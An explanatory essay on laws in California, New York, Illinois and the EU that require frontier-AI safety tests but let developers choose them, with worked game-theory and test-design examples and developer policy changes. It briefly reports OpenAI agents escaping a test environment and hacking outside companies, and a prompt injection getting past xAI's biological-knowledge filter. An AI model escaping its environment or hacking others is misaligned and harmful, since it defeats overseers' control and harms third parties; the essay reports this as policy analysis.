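# Criticism that self-defined AI testing duties invite a race to the bottom

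## Laws that require safety tests but let the developer choose them

A self-defined testing duty is a legal requirement to test an AI model that lets the developer choose the tests, the pass marks or both. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted laws of roughly this type for developers of the most capable models. The laws respond to the worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or attack computer networks on its own. Developers must have some way of checking for these capabilities, and the American laws require them to publish it. None of the four laws specifies a test that a developer must run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which it includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Safety advocates and industry groups both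 criticise the approach, for nearly opposite reasons.

### One cyberattack test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three state laws define it by computing power: a model counts if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer has built one and wants to know whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Its staff set up a simulated company network of thirty machines, give the model an ordinary employee's login, and instruct it to take over the server that holds the backups. They let it try twenty times, with a fixed budget of computing time for each attempt, and it succeeds eight times. This is a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. (A low score is the good result here.)

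A score of eight out of twenty has to be judged against a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the developer must add a safeguard or halt. If the developer sets the threshold at ten, a model that scores eight can be released as it is. If the model scores ten or more, the developer has to apply a safeguard, which is a measure that reduces the risk, such as monitoring accounts for signs of hacking or restricting the full version to vetted security firms. A safety framework is the published plan that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one.

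Nearly everything in the example is a choice. The same model might succeed only twice if the network had an alert defender, or sixteen times if it had better hacking tools and ten times the budget. The threshold of ten could have been five or fifteen, and choosing it requires a judgement about tolerable risk that can't be settled by experiment. Laws differ in who makes these choices and who can overrule them.

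### Four kinds of duty

The loosest duty is to disclose a plan and then follow it. Our developer publishes the thirty-machine test and the threshold of ten, runs the test, and reports a summary of the result. If the model breaks in eight times, the developer may release it. Had the developer set the threshold at eighteen, it could release a model that broke in seventeen times, with no extra safeguard, and still comply. It violates the law if it skips the promised test, or if it releases the model after a score of twelve without adding the safeguard the plan requires at ten. The California, New York and Illinois laws take this form.

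A duty to meet the state of the art, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, ties testing to current knowledge and practice. The developer still designs the test, but others can criticize the design for falling below that standard. If other laboratories routinely give models better tools and larger budgets, and scores double when they do, then a test on a small budget falls short even if the developer's plan allows it. The developer would have to repeat its twenty attempts under better conditions before relying on the result.

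Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, is the care a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. It is an outcome duty, which fixes a level of care or a result and leaves the means open, so the developer may formally run any test it likes. But the duty also covers the decision to release, and a court or regulator applies it, often after something has gone wrong. If the model breaks into a hospital's network, the court asks whether a reasonable developer that knew of the eight successes would have released it without monitoring. Keeping to its own threshold of ten would help the developer's case but not settle it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a duty of this kind. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI firms,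 together with a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

One could dispute whether a standard of reasonable care leaves developers less freedom than a state-of-the-art standard does, because it gives them more choice of tests but less freedom to release a model.

A prescribed test leaves the developer the least discretion. A regulator would specify the network, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and every covered developer would run the same test. If the regulator's limit were five successes, our developer could not release its model without the safeguard the rule required at that score, and its own threshold of ten would be irrelevant. The closest equivalent in the four jurisdictions is a proposal from the Governor of California. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of November 18, recommends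 that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, and that companies undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not law, and a baseline standard would not necessarily specify a test.

### The wording of SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central requirement, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten listed matters. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year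 before.

Because a developer must "implement" and "comply with" its published plan, the state's Attorney General can enforce what was a voluntary promise before 2026. The requirements for the plan's contents are weaker, because the developer need only describe its "approaches" to each item on the list. These items include defining and assessing thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", applying mitigations (safeguards) based on those assessments, using third parties to check them, and incorporating national and international standards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the July 2025 version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

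So the section contains no minimum test. Our developer could replace the simulated network with a multiple-choice quiz on network security and, on the face of the text, still comply, as long as its framework described the quiz and the developer then ran it. The section also sets no minimum threshold, so the developer could lawfully choose ten successes, eighteen or twenty. Nor does the section bar the release of a model that fails. The item on deployment covers only how the developer approaches reviewing its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to release. A failing model is barred only if the developer's own framework bars it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, read California law as a whole the same way in mid-November, finding that nothing in it sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

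The duty still places some constraints on developers. A framework must address all ten matters, although the law sets no minimum for what it says about each. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

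The developer may also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within thirty days of a material modification. A company that expects its next model to score twelve can therefore move the threshold from ten to fifteen, give its reasons, and stay within the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement against outright breaches depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

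SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. It covers models that give a person expert-level assistance with biological or chemical weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The thirty-machine test fits this definition because the model works alone. A developer could arguably leave out a test of how much faster a human hacker works with the model's help, because the cyberattack part of the definition does not seem to cover that danger.

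### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley, notes that the rewrite dropped an annual audit requirement and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

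New York's amended law closely follows California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's ten matters almost word for word, but requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. How much this wording adds will depend on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the Act. The Act mentions further reporting and publication requirements that the office may consider, but does not mention tests.

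Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, went back to the word "approaches". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the feature that distinguishes it from the other two state laws. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and examines the developer's internal controls. The auditor would find out whether our developer really ran its twenty attempts and acted on the score, but the text does not require the auditor to decide whether thirty machines and a small budget made a good test. The framework and audit duties both start on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's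 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same firm sees the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide.

The duties in the New York and Illinois Acts add to any duties under other law. Neither Act lets private parties sue over a breach of the Act itself, but the hospital in the earlier example could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A court would then apply the standard of reasonable care, but only after the harm had occurred.

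Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a different kind of duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that the European Commission can also designate models itself. The Act has no revenue threshold and covers providers outside the EU that place their models on its market. A provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, whereas the American statutes require it to describe an approach to doing so.

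Article 55 still names no test. A provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The state laws have no counterpart to this assessment, which allows the Commission to tell the developer that the thirty-machine network is not good enough. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending EU regulation in force since July 27, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the AI Act's text online, mentions no change to Article 55 in its short summary of the amendments.

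| Law | Who it covers | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
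| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations (presumed) or designated by the Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

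The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's ceiling is $300 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. New York's original ceilings were ten times its current ones, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

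### Why the laws name no test

The usual justification is that the science changes faster than statutes do. A simulated network that no model can breach when a legislature votes may be breached by every model by the time the law takes effect, and replacing the test would need another vote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma: early rules risk entrenching policies that do not work, and late ones leave the public exposed. The report describes SB 53 as meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies check the claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group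 that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented the bill as building on that report in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. New York's legislative findings similarly cite the chance to "leverage industry expertise". The pace of change is a good argument for keeping tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting developers choose them, because an agency with enough staff could also choose the tests and revise its list every few months.

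Safety advocates object that a developer that writes the plan it must follow can satisfy the law with a weak test, a promise too loose to break or a document written for show, all of which cost less than serious work. Industry groups object that the open-ended alternatives, "reasonable care" and "state of the art", are too vague for a developer to know whether it has complied until a court or regulator tells it.

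## Why competition might push developers towards weaker tests

Light testing saves a developer money whether or not it has rivals. But a developer with no rivals would still have some reason to test thoroughly, since customers would leave if its model broke into a hospital's network. Safety advocates argue that competition overrides this reason and starts a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others have done so or might. Gallagher makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. Gallagher argues that companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will converge on the weakest rules, even if nobody involved is negligent.

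The full argument needs five premises:

1. Developers choose their own tests.
2. Thorough tests cost more money and time than light ones.
3. Outsiders cannot tell thorough testing from light testing.
4. A developer that tests lightly gains on a rival that tests thoroughly.
5. No legal minimum stops the slide.

If all five are true, each developer does better by testing lightly, no matter what its rivals do. Most replies to the argument deny one of them.

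The argument is narrower than the worry that companies are racing to build the most capable model, because they could go on racing without testing less if every developer had to pass the same demanding test. The capability race matters here because it makes an early release valuable, which gives developers a reason to avoid slow tests. "Race to the bottom" can also mean governments loosening their rules to attract companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the phrase in both senses in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, and makes pledges about rivals meant to keep developers from undercutting one another. A developer would gain little by leaving New York for looser rules, because the state's law also covers models deployed there.

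### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers each have a business worth 5, in units of $100 million. A thorough test costs 1, mostly in delay. If only one of them tests thoroughly, the other releases first and takes 3 of its business. Every lightly tested model also brings some chance of an accident that would scare customers away from both companies, at an expected cost of 1.5 to each. The numbers are purely illustrative. They give four possible outcomes:

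| | B tests thoroughly | B tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −0.5, B gets 6.5 |
| **A tests lightly** | A gets 6.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both developers test thoroughly, each gets its business of 5 minus the test's cost of 1, which leaves 4. If only one tests lightly, it takes 3 in business from its rival, and its risky model costs each of them 1.5. The light tester then gets 5 + 3 − 1.5 = 6.5, and the thorough tester gets 5 − 1 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5. If both test lightly, neither takes business from the other, but two risky models are on the market, so each developer gets 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.

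Developer A gets 2.5 more from light testing than from thorough testing, whatever B does. If B tests thoroughly, A gets 6.5 from light testing and 4 from thorough testing. If B tests lightly, A gets 2 from light testing and −0.5 from thorough testing. The same is true for B, so both test lightly and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both tested thoroughly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the related question of whether a lab can slow down alone.

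In this example, competition alone is responsible for the weak tests. The gain of 2.5 from light testing is the 1 saved on testing plus the 3 in business won or protected, minus 1.5 for the added accident risk. Without a rival, there would be no business to win or protect. Light testing would then save 1 but add 1.5 in accident risk, so the developer would test thoroughly.

The result would reverse if the expected penalty for light testing (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) were above 2.5. With an expected penalty of 3, a light tester gets 3.5 against a careful rival, less than the 4 it would get by testing thoroughly. Against another light tester it gets −1, less than the −0.5 from thorough testing. Customers could have the same effect by moving more than 2.5 in business to whichever developer tests more thoroughly. A shift of 3 would only cancel the advantage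 of releasing first, without punishing the careless developer, but it would be enough to make thorough testing the better choice.

Developers also face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose each tests thoroughly until the other is caught testing lightly, and tests lightly from then on. A developer that cheats gains 2.5 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating leaves the developer worse off overall if it values each round at more than about 56% of the one before. Anthropic's policy contains a pledge of roughly this kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety, it will match them, and delay its own work if necessary. But this kind of cooperation fails if neither side can see how the other tests, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether competitors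 meet this condition.

### Fines for a broken plan

SB 53 does not supply the missing penalty, because it punishes only departures from the developer's plan. A developer that plans a light test and runs it faces an expected penalty of zero, so its payoff stays at 6.5. Even if the fine applied to light testing, the $1 million maximum is 0.01 in the example's units, so changing the developer's choice would take more than 250 violations, each certain to be punished. Gallagher compares the maximum with Anthropic's annual revenue rate, reportedly near $20 billion in early 2026, or $1 million about every 26 minutes.

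The fine may even encourage weaker tests. A developer that promises a six-month laboratory study risks a fine if it cuts the study short, while a promise to give a quiz is easy to keep. A lawyer trying to reduce the company's legal risk would advise it to promise the quiz, whatever testing it planned to do. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, each keep a document for their legal duties separate from their own safety framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says its practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires.

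The assumption that the law sets no minimum is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can object to the test itself. The largest EU fine for a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would be 3 in the example's units, which is more than the 2.5 advantage of choosing the weaker test. But the fine would change the developer's choice only if the chance of receiving it in full were above five in six.

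Liability for negligence is another possible source of a penalty, and it too would mean that the law sets a minimum. It deters light testing to the extent that thorough testing lowers the developer's expected damages. If thorough testing cut the chance of a $5 billion judgment from 6% to 1%, it would save $250 million, which is exactly the penalty of 2.5 at which light testing stops being profitable. Liability could therefore be enough for harms of that size, if courts could establish what caused them. It would deter less where the harm is largest, because a company can't pay more than it owns and damages beyond that point don't add to its incentive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is hard to tell from the record so far whether fear of lawsuits makes developers test more.

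### What tests cost and who can see them

OpenAI's framework shows how much a developer decides about its own tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, but the group then weighs those scores with other evidence, using what the framework calls "holistic judgment". The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendation on safeguards, though a board committee oversees its decisions.

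Thorough testing also takes time. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators, for "deep dives" that its advisory group can request. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

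Anthropic ran into the same problem with biological risk. When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but quick tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that waited for each trial before each release would fall steadily further behind.

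Less frequent testing isn't always weaker testing, however. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its staff favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. An outsider who compared only the two intervals would probably have thought Anthropic had weakened its testing.

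Disclosure is an appealing reply to the problem that outsiders struggle to tell thorough testing from light testing. If laws force developers to publish their plans and summarise their results, customers, journalists and rivals can identify the laggards and take their business or praise elsewhere. This reply assumes that outsiders can judge from what is disclosed how thorough the testing was. The Midas Project tried to do so with Google in February 2026. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially increases performance, and Google had released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had conducted further safety evaluations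 which confirmed the model was safe to launch. The Midas Project could use the published framework to question Google, but couldn't judge from the answer how thorough the further evaluations were.

So disclosure exposes some departures from a plan, as well as plans that are obviously thin. It does much less to reveal a weak test described in respectable language. Even Anthropic doubted whether it could assess its competitors' safety measures, and a rival developer understands such tests far better than most customers do.

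### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The premise that a developer gains on its rivals by testing lightly is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it concerns hypothetical sales. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that even a safety-minded company has to maximise profit, because it depends on investors and providers of computing power. Developers' own documents are better evidence of what they believe.

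In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

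Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI stood at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI and any other developer with the same clause could then drop to 3, but not to 2. The most careless developer would therefore determine how far the others could drop, and if it fell to 1, their limit would fall too. The condition about overall risk doesn't help much, because it becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless. Once anyone can get help with a weapon from one model, a second model with loose safeguards adds less to the danger.

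The clause lets OpenAI change its safeguards without changing its tests. It is good evidence that OpenAI expected a rival's carelessness to affect the requirements it set for itself, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had tested any model less thoroughly.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. That version separated the measures Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did from more ambitious ones that it recommended for the whole industry but said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

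Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This fits the two-developer example, in which light testing is the better choice even while the rival is still careful, so a developer that expects to be undercut has no reason to wait.

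Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put it more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the remark, and Gallagher attributed it to Kaplan. The company's statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

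Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, disagreed with part of this account. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he didn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. The flaw he described is still the best evidence in the record that competition can affect testing. The old policy implied that, beyond certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or focusing so heavily on security that the effect would be similar. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down like this while others did not.

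The old framework therefore created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in Karnofsky's words, quoted by Gallagher. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But his account suggests that the premise about cost should cover not only the expense of running a thorough test but also what the developer has to do if the result is bad. If a high score would mean a year's delay, a developer has a reason to prefer a test that won't produce a high score, even if the better test is free.

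Anthropic relieved that pressure by weakening the consequences of a bad test result. A developer that no longer has to pause when its model crosses a threshold has less reason to deny that the model has crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, accept this reasoning on balance. They would rather the company openly abandon a commitment than find an excuse not to follow it. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that earlier versions of the policy already let it do so if competitors lacked similar ones.

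The default has changed, though. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. The developer without a rival in the example behaves the same way, for much the same reason.

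Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the same reaction among outside observers, who asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

Lighter testing could fail to give a company an advantage if customers and employees left because of it. Anthropic's change certainly damaged its reputation somewhat. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The anger was foreseeable, and evidently the prospect of it was not enough to deter Anthropic. Reputation also has the same defect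 as SB 53's fines, because the commenters were angry about a broken promise and a company that had never promised to pause would not have provoked that anger.

### Whether competition can raise standards

Anthropic had hoped for the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards because others have done so. In its own assessment of the first two and a half years, Anthropic counted this as a partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies built filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic with a framework. This record gives some support to Anthropic's view that a careful developer need not lose ground to a careless one.

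The practice of publishing a framework spread most clearly. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that their effectiveness remained uncertain. The filters are better evidence because they are working safeguards. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something very like its policy. Anthropic introduced that level of protection on its own, "at reasonable costs", but did not expect to be able to do the same with the higher levels.

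The new policy makes a similar distinction. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. But the pledge covers only safeguards that are fairly easy to match. Companies copied each other's safety measures while those measures were manageable, and Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise when it expected to have to act on it soon. A thorough test that takes months and may force a pause is closer to that promise than to the measures companies copied.

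Developers have sometimes accepted delays without an agreement, which counts against any claim that competition always prevents them from doing so. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, while Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying its next round of training by at least six weeks to make its models safer, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

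OpenAI's decision came soon after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, which probably made the danger of another accident look larger. In the example, once a developer expects to lose more than 4, instead of 1.5, to accidents from its own light testing, thorough testing is the better choice even without a law. But a developer can respond this way only if it knows about the danger, and light tests make it less likely to find out.

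### OpenAI asks for shared rules

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition calling for an international framework to slow development. Axios reported that they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for preventing any lab from slowing down alone. In September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols.

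On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. It cited its own pause in September, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

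This is what we would expect from the two-developer example. Both developers prefer the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 2, so each has a reason to support a rule that binds them both and a reason not to go first. But a lab that describes restraint as ruinous is also excusing itself for showing less of it, which makes its claim weaker evidence. The same applies to OpenAI's clause on careless rivals and Anthropic's new policy. Still, the companies did more than complain about competition, since OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards and Anthropic gave up a commitment that had earned it much of its reputation for caution.

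OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. A shared measure would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would not by itself let outsiders check the results. Faisal notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, and that OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code that outsiders can't examine. Constantin points out that the proposal also didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without a checker or a penalty, a developer would still have the same incentive to test lightly.

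### When plans written by firms work

For decades, regulators in other industries have relied on safety plans written by firms. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food processor, for example, may have to identify where contamination could enter its product, set a limit for each point, and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules can work when firms differ too much for one method to suit them all, and when the government would struggle to measure the result directly.

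Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, since nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard prevented. It is less clear that developers differ enough. A handful of companies build fairly similar models and look for many of the same dangers, so a common test might suit them.

Coglianese and Lazer found that regulation based on firms' own plans involves officials more deeply in a firm's work than ordinary rules do, because officials have to intervene at several stages and because it is often unclear what counts as good management. They accept that firms choose their own methods and that careful work is expensive. Their account offers an answer to the race argument only if officials can judge the plans and insist on better ones. SB 53 gives California no power to send a plan back for having tests that are too easy.

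## What makes a chosen test weak, and how weak the published plans are

A test is weak if it is unlikely to detect a danger that is present. Even if a developer runs a weak test honestly and reports the score correctly, a dangerous model will usually pass. With a strong test, such as one that required a safeguard after one successful break-in in twenty attempts, a developer would catch nearly every dangerous model but also restrict many harmless ones. Safety advocates worry mainly about missed dangers because developers gain a competitive advantage from those errors.

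### The same model at half the effort

Suppose a model would break into the simulated network on 60% of its attempts if it had as much computing time as a serious attacker would pay for. The developer gives it that much time, lets it try twenty times, and requires a safeguard if it succeeds at least ten times. The model succeeds twelve times on average and has about an 87% chance of triggering that requirement.

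Now suppose the developer halves the computing time for each attempt, and the success rate drops to 40%. The average score falls to eight, and the chance of reaching ten falls to 24%. The model is as dangerous as before, but three times out of four the developer will release it without the safeguard. The success rates are invented, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Test | Average score | Chance of detecting the danger |
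|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, full computing time, threshold of 10 | 12 | 87% |
| 10 attempts, full computing time, threshold of 5 | 6 | 83% |
| 20 attempts, half the computing time, threshold of 10 | 8 | 24% |
| 20 attempts, full computing time, threshold of 15 | 12 | 13% |
| 20 attempts, half the computing time, threshold of 15 | 8 | 0.2% |

Halving the number of attempts makes little difference beyond adding noise to the measurement, but halving the time allowed for each attempt lowers the measured ability. An outsider who reads only that a model succeeded in eight of twenty attempts can't tell whether it is a mediocre hacker given plenty of time or a dangerous one given little.

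### Five choices that weaken a test

The last two rows show the effect of a high threshold. Outsiders can at least criticise a high threshold if the developer publishes it, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives no figures in its framework for its safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. xAI tests its Grok models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Human experts score about 22%, although xAI cautions that such baselines probably underestimate specialists in the exact subject. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% and remained below the thresholds. Outsiders can infer only that any threshold for this test is more than three times the experts' score.

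Developers also decide how hard to push a model or safeguard. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter for restricted biological knowledge missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of requests with an added prompt injection, which is text designed to trick the filter. xAI's framework at the time allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 5% of restricted queries. The two results fall on opposite sides of that limit, though the model may still refuse requests that the filter misses. The watchdog AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied to requests with such tricks or only to plain ones.

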